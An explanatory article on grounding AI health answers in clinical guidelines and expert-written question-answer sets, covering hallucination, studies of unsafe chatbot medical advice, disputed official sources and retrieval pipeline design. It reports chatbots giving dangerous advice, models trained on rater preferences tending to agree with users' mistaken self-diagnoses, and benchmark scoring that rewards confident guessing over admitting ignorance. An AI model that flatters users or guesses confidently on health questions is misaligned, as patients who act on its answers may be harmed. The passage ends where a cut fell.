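# Grounding AI health answers in clinical guidelines or expert-written question-answer sets

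## How a language model answers a health question, and what grounding adds

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on language models. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reports that over 230 million people a week use it for health and wellness advice, a figure that the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) repeats with concern. By default, a model answers from what it learned in training. Grounding means basing an answer on identified source text rather than on training alone. For health questions, that text usually comes from official clinical guidelines or a collection of questions that experts have already answered.

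### One question, three answers

A patient on the medicines website Drugs.com asks, *Can I take ibuprofen for a headache while I'm taking Lisinopril?* Lisinopril is a common tablet for high blood pressure. Shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription, so many people in this position will just take it, but the two drugs interact. A computer system can approach the question in three ways.

A language model that answers without looking anything up composes its reply from patterns in its training text. Warnings about this pair of drugs are easy to find on the web, so the reply will probably be broadly correct. It is less certain to be right about details such as which painkiller the patient should take instead, and at what dose. On these, the reply will tend towards the advice that was most common in the training text, and the patient cannot see where that advice came from. Any reference the model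 adds may be made up.

Alternatively, the system can search a guideline before the model writes anything. The *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones, 2025) gives the joint advice of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, including a table of substances that may raise blood pressure. Ibuprofen is an NSAID (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug). The table's row on NSAIDs advises avoiding systemic ones, which circulate through the whole body, when possible and considering other painkillers, such as NSAID gels. The same row limits acetaminophen (paracetamol) to just under 4 grams a day. A model given this row can advise against the ibuprofen and cite the page. But the row is about blood pressure. It doesn't mention lisinopril specifically or the kidneys, where the acute danger lies.

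The remaining option is to find an expert answer to this exact question, such as Patient.info's *Can I take Lisinopril and Ibuprofen together?* (2026), which clinicians wrote and peer reviewed. They explain that ibuprofen blocks prostaglandins, chemicals that keep the kidney's blood vessels open, and so reduces blood flow to the kidneys and works against the lisinopril. They advise against regular use, call paracetamol "generally a safer choice", and tell anyone who must take ibuprofen to use the lowest dose for the shortest time. They also list the signs that should send the patient to a doctor (less urine, swollen ankles, unusual tiredness) and warn that a diuretic, or water tablet, raises the risk further. A system that has this text mainly needs to recognise that the question matches, but the text doesn't help a patient who asks about a different pair of drugs.

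The two vetted texts differ slightly on paracetamol. The British clinicians recommend it as the safer drug, while the American committee lists it in the same row as the NSAIDs, among substances that may raise blood pressure. Both can be right, since a drug may be safer than ibuprofen and still need a limit. But a patient who saw only one of the texts would get a different impression depending on which one it was.

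### Why a model's memory is unreliable

A language model has a "memory" only in a loose sense. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's predictions fit a huge body of text, and each document leaves only a tendency to produce certain words after certain others. The same process produces true and false sentences in the same confident style. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is fabricated, or that contradicts the source or established knowledge.

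Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation. They start from a task easier than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count as valid whatever scores above a threshold. A model that rarely wrote errors would therefore also be a good sorter. It follows that on any subject where the model sorts badly, it must also write errors. Their bound is:

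err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies as valid or erroneous in a test set that is half valid statements and half errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For arbitrary facts, the last two terms are small. Birthdays are the standard example, since no pattern connects a name to a date and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them after this first stage of training.

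Drugs come in classes, so a model that has learned the general pattern for NSAIDs can get much right about any one of them. But an exact dose for a small child, or the interaction of two rarely prescribed drugs, is more like an isolated fact that is hard to infer from a general pattern.

A model could avoid the error by declining to answer. Later training should teach this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. They examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. When "I don't know" earns no credit, even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average. Adding a search tool does not change this incentive, because the scoring still favours a guess when the search fails to yield a confident answer.

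*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations for hallucination. The first is that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs, which Xu and colleagues proved in 2024. This is less alarming than it sounds, because patients' questions are only a tiny part of all possible inputs. The second is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. This is a worry when a patient's question contains a mistaken self-diagnosis.

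Medical advice also changes, and the model's memory does not update with it. The American College of Cardiology's *Guidelines Made Simple* (2018), a digest of the 2017 blood pressure guideline, lists acetaminophen and tramadol as alternatives to NSAIDs. The 2025 edition no longer lists tramadol as an alternative, and it includes acetaminophen among the drugs suspected of raising blood pressure. By then, the older advice had had eight years to spread online.

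Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tried to measure the effect in *Facts Fade Fast*, using Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question and are revised as evidence arrives. On 512 questions, the verdict (supported, refuted, or not enough information) had changed between editions. For instance, reviewers could not tell in 2011 whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. The team put these questions to eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, without any source text, and between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the outdated verdict.

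That range is weaker evidence than it seems, because with three verdicts to choose from, blind guessing would match the old one a third of the time. Two other results are stronger evidence. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, though mostly by small margins. And on the full collection of 16,501 questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before it, a decline that begins well before the models' training data end in 2023. A likely cause is that older reviews tend to have their titles mentioned more often in training text, as is the case for OLMo 2, whose training text is open to inspection.

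### How often general chatbots answer badly

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in late 2024 on 222 questions of the sort people type into a search engine. Physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one, and marked an answer as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.6% problematic answers, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama 3.1 (43.2%). Unsafe answers, those that could harm a patient who acted on them, ranged from 5% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. More than one chatbot recommended giving infants water, which can kill them. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk from the affected breast.

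Only one physician judged each answer, and the study did not include doctors' answers for comparison, so it is hard to say how much worse than ordinary care the chatbots' answers were. The most common fault was failing to ask the patient anything. The chatbots nearly always answered at once, although the right answer often depended on a fact they did not have. Grounding an answer in source text cannot supply that fact. A passage on kidney injury may warn about diuretics, but someone still has to find out whether the patient takes one.

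Nicholas Tiller and colleagues reported worse results in an audit published in BMJ Open. In February 2025 they put 50 questions each to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts found 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). The researchers chose these topics because misinformation is common in them and, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, designed the prompts to "strain" the models towards bad advice. The 49.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for everyday questions. The New Daily (2026) reports that the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions and that none reliably produced a fully accurate list of references, both of which bear on whether a reader could have caught the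 errors.

Narrower evaluations have been more favourable. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, five consumer chatbots were generally rated well for accuracy on questions about shingles, but their safety advice had gaps and they attributed sources poorly. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* rates the answers of Copilot and Gemini as highly accurate but only moderately complete. The error rate evidently depends heavily on the topic and on how the question is asked. It also depends on when the chatbots were tested. The percentages from Draelos and colleagues describe chatbots at the end of 2024, and newer models have since replaced all four that they tested.

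### The case for grounding as an argument

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to ground an answer. Software searches a collection of text for the passages most relevant to the question. The language model then receives the question and those passages, and uses them to answer.

The store may be a guideline corpus, a searchable collection of official clinical or public health documents, like the one that would hold the blood pressure table. Or it may be a question-answer set, in which an expert has written or approved an answer to each question, as with the page on lisinopril and ibuprofen. The model on its own, without any retrieved text, is the base model, and the claim for grounding is always a comparison with it. The argument has five premises:

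1. The source is right and current.
2. The source covers the question.
3. The system finds the right text.
4. The model uses that text and reports it faithfully.
5. The reader can check the result.

Therefore a grounded answer deserves more belief than an ungrounded one.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose a corpus still contains the 2018 digest. The system finds the right row, the model reports it exactly, and the patient follows the link and sees that it matches, but the advice includes tramadol, which the current table has dropped. Outdated advice can do more harm in cancer care. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the European urology guideline, which in 2025 removed its recommendations for sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its American approval for urothelial cancer.

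A source may answer only part of a patient's question. The NHS's *Lisinopril* page lists ibuprofen among medicines that "may not mix well" with the drug, but gives no reason and suggests no alternative. A search may also miss fuller guidance. NHS Scotland's *Chapter 10* has the kidney warning that the American table lacks, but the warning is in a chapter on muscle and joint disease and uses the abbreviation "ACEI" for the class of drugs that includes lisinopril. A search for "lisinopril" and "headache" could easily miss it.

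A model given the right passage may not use all of it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the text of updated guidelines. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses and was clinically correct in 80.2%, but it fully incorporated the revision in only 58.5%. In the strongest model, the gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it was still 20.1 percentage points.

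Unlike premises 1 to 4, which concern whether the answer is true, premise 5 concerns whether the reader can tell. A system could satisfy the other four without showing any source, but its users would have to take its accuracy on trust. Checking is also harder with some sources than with others. A patient can read the Patient.info page in a couple of minutes, whereas the American table is on page 24 of a technical document for clinicians.

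If each of premises 1 to 4 holds for nine questions in ten (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four hold for about 66 questions in 100. The model may still know the answers to some of the other 34, but a wrong or partial passage can also lead it to get wrong a question it would have got right alone. If the base model gets 78 in 100 right, roughly Claude's share of acceptable answers in the study by Draelos and colleagues, the grounded system must get about 12 of those 34 right to match it. Grounding with several stages that each fail occasionally may therefore gain very little over a good base model, and the better the base model, the more reliable each stage has to be.

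Researchers seldom measure the stages one at a time. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems in health care. Only 47 evaluated retrieval separately, and 41 checked whether the retrieved text supported the answer. Most of the rest can show how well a whole system did on a test, but not which stage was responsible for the result.

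## What clinician verification does and does not guarantee

The case for grounding assumes that the source is correct and current. Developers usually defend this assumption by saying that clinicians have verified the text. That can mean that clinicians wrote or reviewed it, that an official body endorsed it, or only that it appeared in a reputable outlet. Any one of these can be true without the others.

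### Four things called "verified"

A doctor's answer to a patient's question on a website counts as clinician-written text. Medical training makes gross errors less likely, but a doctor can still misremember a dose or answer questions outside their specialty, and often nobody else reads the answer before it goes online.

Review means that clinicians check a text, whoever wrote it. The American Medical Association's *Patient Information from the AMA*, for example, offers thousands of articles and videos, all "reviewed by licensed doctors". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the reviewer was a specialist, whether they compared the article with the research or only looked for obvious mistakes, or how long ago they reviewed it.

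An official body endorses a text by publishing it as its own position, as a health ministry does with a vaccination schedule. Endorsement makes somebody answerable for the text, but whether it is also good evidence that the text is true depends on how the body reached its position.

In its loosest sense, "verified" describes the outlet rather than the text. Consumer Reports, an American consumer magazine, advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it means accepting or rejecting whole publishers at a time. The journals also have to be reputable, because publication alone is no check. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* recounts a hoax in which papers described an invented disease that gave people red, irritated eyes from too much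 screen time. The papers named a non-existent university and a made-up city, and one line admitted that the whole paper was invented. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the disease to users who described their symptoms.

The same article cites a Lancet study in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims as true and the worst accepted more than half. Those were general-purpose chatbots, and specialised health tools may do better. Still, it would be unwise to let the model vet the documents, so somebody has to choose them before they reach the model.

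### How a committee makes and grades a guideline

Official endorsement is most valuable when it follows a demanding procedure. Germany's umbrella body for medical societies, the AWMF, classifies guidelines by how they were developed. In the lowest class, S1, a group of experts agrees on advice informally. An S2 guideline adds either a systematic evidence search or a formal consensus method, and an S3 guideline has both. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 156-page S3 guideline on cancer of the oral cavity that 24 medical societies and other organisations developed.

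In a systematic search, the committee fixes its questions and its rules for which studies count before it looks at the results, so that members cannot simply cite the studies that suit them. The evidence then receives a level. In the oral cancer guideline, levels run from 1++, for high-quality meta-analyses (which pool the results of several studies), down to 4, for expert opinion. Formal consensus means that delegates debate and vote on each recommendation under set rules, which makes it harder for one eminent professor to settle the matter. Each recommendation ends up with one of four labels:

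| Label | Wording | What it tells the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| A | "shall" (German *soll*) | Strong recommendation, resting on high-quality evidence |
| B | "should" (*sollte*) | Moderate recommendation |
| 0 | "may" (*kann*) | Open recommendation |
| Expert consensus | Any of the three verbs | The committee relied on clinical expertise because evidence was lacking |

The evidence level rates how far to trust the studies, while the grade reflects how strongly the committee recommends acting on them after also weighing harms, burdens and what patients tend to want. If excellent trials show that a drug helps a little and has nasty side effects, a committee could reasonably write that clinicians "may" offer it, even though the evidence is level 1++.

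One doctor's answer to one patient, by contrast, comes with no record of a search, no vote, and possibly no second reader. If the doctor writes that the patient "should" take paracetamol, the patient cannot tell whether the advice is based on trials or habit. Every entry in a large collection of such answers has the same weakness, unless someone pays for a second check.

The doctor's answer does have the advantage of addressing what the patient asked. A guideline committee picks its own questions, mostly ones that matter to doctors choosing a treatment. It might spend months on when to remove lymph nodes from the neck and never discuss whether the patient can eat curry afterwards. A developer who chooses guidelines over doctors' answers therefore gets more reliable statements, but is less likely to find one that fits the patient's question.

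### Out of date, in conflict, or resting on opinion

A guideline developed by the best procedure can still mislead readers, most simply by going out of date. The searching, drafting and voting that make an S3 guideline trustworthy also make it slow to revise, especially when 24 organisations take part. In July 2026, Vollmer and colleagues were still supplying language models with the March 2021 version of the oral cancer guideline. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, for use before and after surgery in some patients with locally advanced head and neck cancer, which includes cancers of the mouth. A system that answers strictly from the 2021 text will omit this treatment option.

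A base model with more recent training data might well mention the drug, so grounding could make the answer worse on this point. Testers would also easily miss the omission if they took their answer key from the same guideline, because the key would omit the drug too. The practical remedy is to store each document's version date, show it to the reader, and remove the document when a new edition appears.

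Two official bodies can also disagree when both are up to date. A patient whose blood pressure at the clinic is 134/84 has stage 1 hypertension under the 2025 American guideline, which sets the threshold at 130/80. The same patient does not have hypertension under the guidance of NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England and uses a threshold of 140/90. The two committees considered much the same trials but differed over how much benefit justifies giving millions more people a diagnosis. Further evidence may not settle that, since it is partly a question of values.

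A system with both guidelines in its store might retrieve either one, and the patient's diagnosis would then depend on the search software. Or it might retrieve both and blend them into a threshold that no committee has proposed. The best answer would give both figures and the country each belongs to. A developer who avoids the problem by loading only one guideline has decided for the patient which one applies. This is fine, and arguably correct, for a service that operates in one country, but a chatbot on the open web doesn't always have information about where its user lives.

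The German oncology guidelines use the same three verbs to express the strength of evidence-based and expert-consensus recommendations, though the expert-consensus ones have no letter grade. A "shall" based on the committee's opinion therefore reads the same as a "shall" based on several meta-analyses. Only the label beside the sentence distinguishes them, and it is easily lost when software splits a document into short passages or a model paraphrases one.

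A system should include recommendations based on expert consensus, since some are as certain as anything in medicine. No one will ever run a trial in which half the patients with a suspicious growth in the mouth go without a biopsy, so the advice to take one will never have trial evidence behind it. Other consensus recommendations, perhaps on how often to see a patient after treatment, record a reasonable habit that a good study could overturn. Because the "expert consensus" label covers both kinds, a careful answer would include the label and, where the guideline gives them, the committee's reasons. It would also preserve the difference between the German verbs *soll* and *sollte*, which mark different grades of recommendation. A model that translates both as "doctors recommend" loses the grade, even if it keeps every medical fact.

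### An official source in dispute: America.gov

In all of these cases the official body was trying to follow the evidence. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) presents a harder problem. Its website used to say that studies show "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism, but the agency rewrote the page in November 2025. National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) reports that the change stunned the agency's own scientists and added false information. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) describes the new text as suggesting that vaccines may cause autism. Both outlets are openly hostile to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who oversees the CDC, but the rewriting is not in doubt, and no discovery prompted it. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's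 own research had still not produced evidence of a link by August 2026. By then the administration was already carrying out a presidential order to change childhood vaccination. The same month, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* that Kennedy had made false, misleading or baseless claims about autism, vaccination and acetaminophen in pregnancy.

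A developer would have had good reason to put the CDC's website on a list of trusted sources in 2024. The rewriting did not change the web address or the agency's name, so software that checks only where a text comes from would not have detected it.

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok assisted in its development. Its health answers cite the CDC and other agencies under Kennedy. The next day, Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She had asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and reported that it got some things right and others wrong. Her test was one doctor's reading of one set of answers, a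 day after launch. It also leaned towards subjects on which Kennedy disagrees with most of the medical profession, so it is a poor guide to how the chatbot would answer questions on uncontroversial topics, such as treating a sprained ankle.

Another tester's report, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), includes one of the chatbot's better answers, which contradicts President Trump's August claim that the United States was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. The chatbot said that the country does not require 72 shots and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians. It added that CDC materials describe protection against 14 diseases before the age of two, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections below the number of diseases. But Paul Offit, a professor of pediatrics at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, considers the chatbot's information on vaccines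 false and biased, according to Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026). That is an advocacy group's summary of a critic's opinion, which is weaker evidence than a set of printed answers would be.

The two verdicts are compatible. "Only from official government sources" restricts where text comes from. This produces a good answer when the official text is accurate, as on the number of injections, even if that answer embarrasses the president. But if the official text is wrong, the rule excludes the outside research that would correct it. Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is whether the source text supports everything in the answer, from factual accuracy, which is whether the answer is true. A chatbot that accurately summarised the rewritten autism page would be faithful but would mislead parents. A base model without access to the page might well do better, because it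 would draw on decades of published studies.

The operator of a chatbot can also change its answers without editing any document. Legum found that on launch day, America.gov explained in the morning that grocery prices had not fallen sharply, refused to answer the question in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by the evening. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) also reports that the chatbot stopped addressing certain political questions, prompting speculation that the administration had interfered. None of these were health questions, but the same controls could apply to health.

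When an official source is disputed, a developer can check whether the body behind it can show the evidence search, vote and grade that support its statement. An official who simply rewrites a web page cannot show these. This test is better than dropping every government page, which would discard a lot of sound material, but it has limits because officials can also change who sits on the committee. In October 2026, the administration was appealing a court decision that blocked Kennedy's chosen appointees from a federal vaccine advisory panel, according to a news summary on Viral Truths, a website about vaccines. On contested topics, it therefore seems wise to include guidance from more than one body, preferably bodies that do not answer to the same minister.

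### What a licence covers

Developers also need the right to use a text. US federal government works are not copyrighted within the United States, so anyone there can use CDC pages for free. Journals, medical societies and commercial health publishers mostly own their text and can charge for it. In 2025, Harvard Medical School licensed its consumer health articles to Microsoft for its Copilot chatbot. That year, the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also signed content agreements with OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors.

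The material in these deals has had different kinds of review. Harvard's doctors check articles that explain settled medicine to the public. A journal's peer reviewers judge whether a paper's data support its conclusions, and the paper usually reports a single study. A guideline committee would weigh that study against all the others, including any that found the opposite. A new trial in a leading journal and a grade A recommendation both count as vetted text, so a chatbot that draws on excellent journals can still give a patient the result of one unrepresentative study.

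In either case, reviewers checked the articles before the AI company used them. A company that announces a partnership with a famous medical publisher is telling the public where its text comes from. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone at the publisher reads the chatbot's answers.

### A verified document and an unverified answer

When clinicians approve a document, they approve particular sentences in a particular setting. A grounded system then selects some of those sentences, usually rewrites them, and applies them to a person the clinicians never had in mind. Each step can introduce an error.

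Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol a feverish three-year-old can have. A system might find the limit in the American blood pressure table, just under 4 grams a day, which is for adults. It could quote the figure exactly and link to the right page, and the dose could still poison the child. Further checking of the document would not prevent this, because the committee's work was sound and the error lies in applying an adult limit to a question about a child.

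Errors also occur when the model has the right passage. When Vollmer and colleagues gave models the relevant parts of the German guideline, 4% of the answers still contained hallucinated content. A chatbot published alongside official guidelines may also fail to follow them. The US government launched realfood.gov in connection with its January 2026 dietary guidelines and gave the site a chat tool that runs on Grok. Some of the tool's answers contradicted those guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*. The departments responsible did not answer questions about what safeguards ensured accuracy.

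Doctors who lend their names to chatbots seem well aware that their involvement does not guarantee each answer. Gounder, who tested America.gov, offers an AI version of herself. In *chat with my video avatar*, she warns users that the system generates its responses automatically and that they may be incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Her expertise went into the avatar, but she does not read each reply before the user does. Consumer Reports advises readers to restrict the chatbot to good sources, but also to follow the links and check that the summary is accurate.

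A clinician's approval carries over to the answer when the system shows the approved text unaltered and the text fits the question, as can happen with a question-answer set. Once a model rewrites the text, the approval no longer covers the words the patient reads. The developer then needs an error rate as evidence instead, which requires clinicians to review a large sample of the system's answers to real questions and repeat the review whenever the developer changes the model or the documents.

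## How retrieval from guideline documents works

NICE has hundreds of guidelines, which average 9,611 words each. A retrieval pipeline is a series of programs that searches a collection like this for the few paragraphs relevant to a question.

Two British teams have described their pipelines in detail. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a system on 300 NICE guidelines. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) used 687 public health documents from the UK government, on subjects from vaccination to radiation.

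### From document to passages

The first step is parsing, or turning the published file into text that software can search. This step was easy for Lewis and colleagues because NICE supplies its guidelines in XML, a format that labels every heading, list and table. They converted the XML to Markdown, a simpler format that keeps the same structure. Many other bodies publish only PDFs, which mostly record the position of each word on the page.

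Splitting a guideline into passages causes the most trouble with tables. In a dosing table, "10 mg" makes sense only with the drug name at the start of its row and the heading at the top of its column. Software that reads the page as one stream of text and cuts it every 500 characters can easily put the heading in one passage and the dose in another. The model may then receive a dose without the heading that shows which patients it applies to.

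Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, tested a remedy on 26 guidelines in English and Chinese. They stored each table row separately, with its column headings attached. For 83 questions with answers in tables, the right item was among the first five results 74.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% when they stored each element of the page without its context. The new method did worse on questions about ordinary text (43.6% against 53.5%) because it bundled several paragraphs together. It also found the right item for only 2 of the 15 flowchart questions. Lin and Du had planned to store each flowchart arrow as a separate step, but they did this for only one English guideline. This is a serious gap because cancer guidelines often set out treatment choices as flowcharts.

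A developer can also fix the document by hand. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* describes a hepatitis C chatbot whose developers deleted page headers and reference numbers from one guideline and rewrote its drug-interaction tables as lists. This much work is reasonable for one guideline, but probably not for 300 that keep changing.

Next, the software splits the text into passages. A passage should be short enough to deal with one topic and long enough to make sense alone. Lewis and colleagues cut their guidelines at the main headings, then divided anything over 600 tokens (roughly 450 words; a token is a word or part of one) at a subheading or paragraph break. They repeated 50 tokens on both sides of each of these breaks so that no sentence lost its context. They merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with a neighbour, which gave 10,195 passages in total.

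Feldman and colleagues also split at headings, which gave 5,358 passages. They attached to each passage all the headings above it, so a paragraph headed "Dosage" still carries the name of its vaccine. They did not limit passage length. When the right passage was longer than 700 or 800 words, the search usually still found it but was much less likely to rank it first. A long passage tends to cover several topics, so it matches no single question closely.

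How the reference text is split can greatly affect the accuracy of the answers. Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, asked the same model 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery, changing only how they split the text. Answers were 87% accurate when they split it wherever the topic changed, and 50% accurate when they cut it into pieces of about 1,000 characters. The gap probably overstates the benefit of splitting by topic, because the topic-based passages also had short machine-written headings and could be up to 500 words long. That is about three times the length of the others, so the model may have had more to read.

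### Keyword search

The older way to search passages is to look for the words in the question. The standard method, BM25, gives each passage D a score for the question Q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) ]

The sum runs over the words q in the question. f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average length of all passages. The developer chooses k₁ and b. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is:

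IDF(q) = log[ (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1 ]

N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a store of 10,195 passages, a drug name that appears in 10 of them has an IDF of 6.9, while a word like "treatment" that appears in 2,000 has an IDF of 1.6. A match on the drug name therefore counts about four times as much.

The rest of the formula keeps repetition and length from distorting the score. Suppose k₁ is 1.5, a common setting, and the passage is of average length. One mention of the word multiplies its IDF by 1, two mentions by 1.43, and ten mentions by only 2.17. The setting b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long passages, which are more likely to contain any given word.

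BM25 is fast, and anyone can check why it ranked a passage highly. But it matches words without regard to their meaning. The NHS Scotland chapter gets no score for "lisinopril" because it uses "ACEI" instead.

### Search by embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A separate program, the embedding model, is trained to produce similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The best embedding model in the NICE study, Voyage-3-Large, uses 2,048 numbers per passage. The system computes embeddings for all passages in advance. When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding, multiplies it with each passage's embedding number by number, and adds up the products. The passages with the highest totals are the closest matches. This kind of search, called dense retrieval, can connect "lisinopril" with "ACEI" if the two appeared together often enough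 in the embedding model's training data.

A passage may closely match a question's topic even when its recommendation doesn't apply to the case described. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the question is whether to consider dissolving a blood clot through a catheter for people whose symptoms have lasted a month. The right NICE passage gets a similarity score of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, but it recommends considering the treatment when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days. Although the search found the right passage, the model still has to apply the 14-day limit to answer correctly.

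It isn't settled whether keyword or embedding search works better for guidelines. In the NICE study, the embedding model Voyage-3-Large ranked the right passage first for 71.8% of test questions, compared with 48.2% for BM25, a keyword method. But in the public health study, BM25 scored 65%, ahead of four of the eight embedding models. One of those four was MedCPT, which was built for medical search and scored only 24%.

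Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, found that BM25 keyword search did slightly better than embedding models on two German guidelines, about stroke and narrowed neck arteries. BM25 put the right passage in the top five for 82.0% of questions, compared with 78.4% for the best embedding model, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that embedding models handle specialist medical words poorly when those words were rare in their training data. If so, keyword search would be particularly useful for drug names, because similar names can refer to different drugs.

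### Merging the two lists

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The raw scores are on different scales, so adding them up would make little sense. The usual method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in the two lists. In the weighted version that Feldman and colleagues used, a passage d scores:

R(d) = α / (c + dense rank) + (1 − α) / (c + keyword rank)

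The dense rank is the passage's position in the embedding search. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much that search counts, and c is a constant, usually 60. Suppose α is 0.5, so that both searches count equally, and compare two passages:

| Passage | Dense rank | Keyword rank | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5/63 + 0.5/61 = 0.01613 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 0.5/61 + 0.5/72 = 0.01514 |

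Passage A comes first because it ranked well in both lists, even though the embedding search ranked B higher. The constant c favors passages that rank well in both. If c were 0, first place in a list would add twice as much to a passage's score as second place. With c at 60, it adds less than 2% more, so one first place cannot make up for a poor position in the other list. If the developer raises α above about 0.83, the embedding search has enough weight to put B ahead of A.

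In the public health study, merging improved the results of all eight embedding models. The strongest, NV-Embed-v2, ranked the right passage first 76% of the time without merging and 80% with it, while the weak EmbeddingGemma rose from 27% to 63%. These gains are slightly overstated, because the team chose the best α for each model using the same questions it reported results on.

In the NICE study, merging Voyage-3-Large with BM25 lowered the share of right passages ranked first from 71.8% to 69.9% and raised the share in the top ten from 98.5% to 98.9%. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) found that merging did not improve accuracy on medical exam questions and made the system more than three times slower. Merging seems most useful for developers who have to use a small embedding model,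 for example because a hospital wants to run everything on its own computers.

### Reranking and the prompt

An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, so it can't compare them in detail. A reranker is a model that processes them together and scores how well the passage answers the question. Reranking is more precise but too slow for thousands of passages, so the system applies it only to a shortlist.

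Lewis and colleagues reranked the top 15 passages from the merged list. This raised the share of questions with the right passage in first place from 69.9% to 81%, and in the top ten from 98.9% to 99.1%. Reranking could not help when the right passage was missing from those 15, but this was the case for only about 1 question in 200.

Sultana and colleagues had the language model rewrite each exam question as a short search query, then reranked up to 150 candidates and kept six. For example, a long story about a boy with asthma became "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". Without retrieval, their model answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. Plain embedding search raised this to 59.1%, rewriting to 60.0% and reranking to 60.5%. Most of the gain came from embedding search, the simplest step, and the differences between the later steps are small enough to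 be noise.

Finally, the system puts the question and the top passages into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. Lewis and colleagues supplied ten passages and instructed the model to use nothing else, to copy any relevant table intact, and to give only links that appeared in the passages. If none of the passages was relevant, the model was to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found". Declining to answer when the source has no answer is called abstention. The team did not properly test whether models abstain as instructed, so it is unknown how the system behaves on a question outside NICE's guidance.

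### How good the NICE system's answers are

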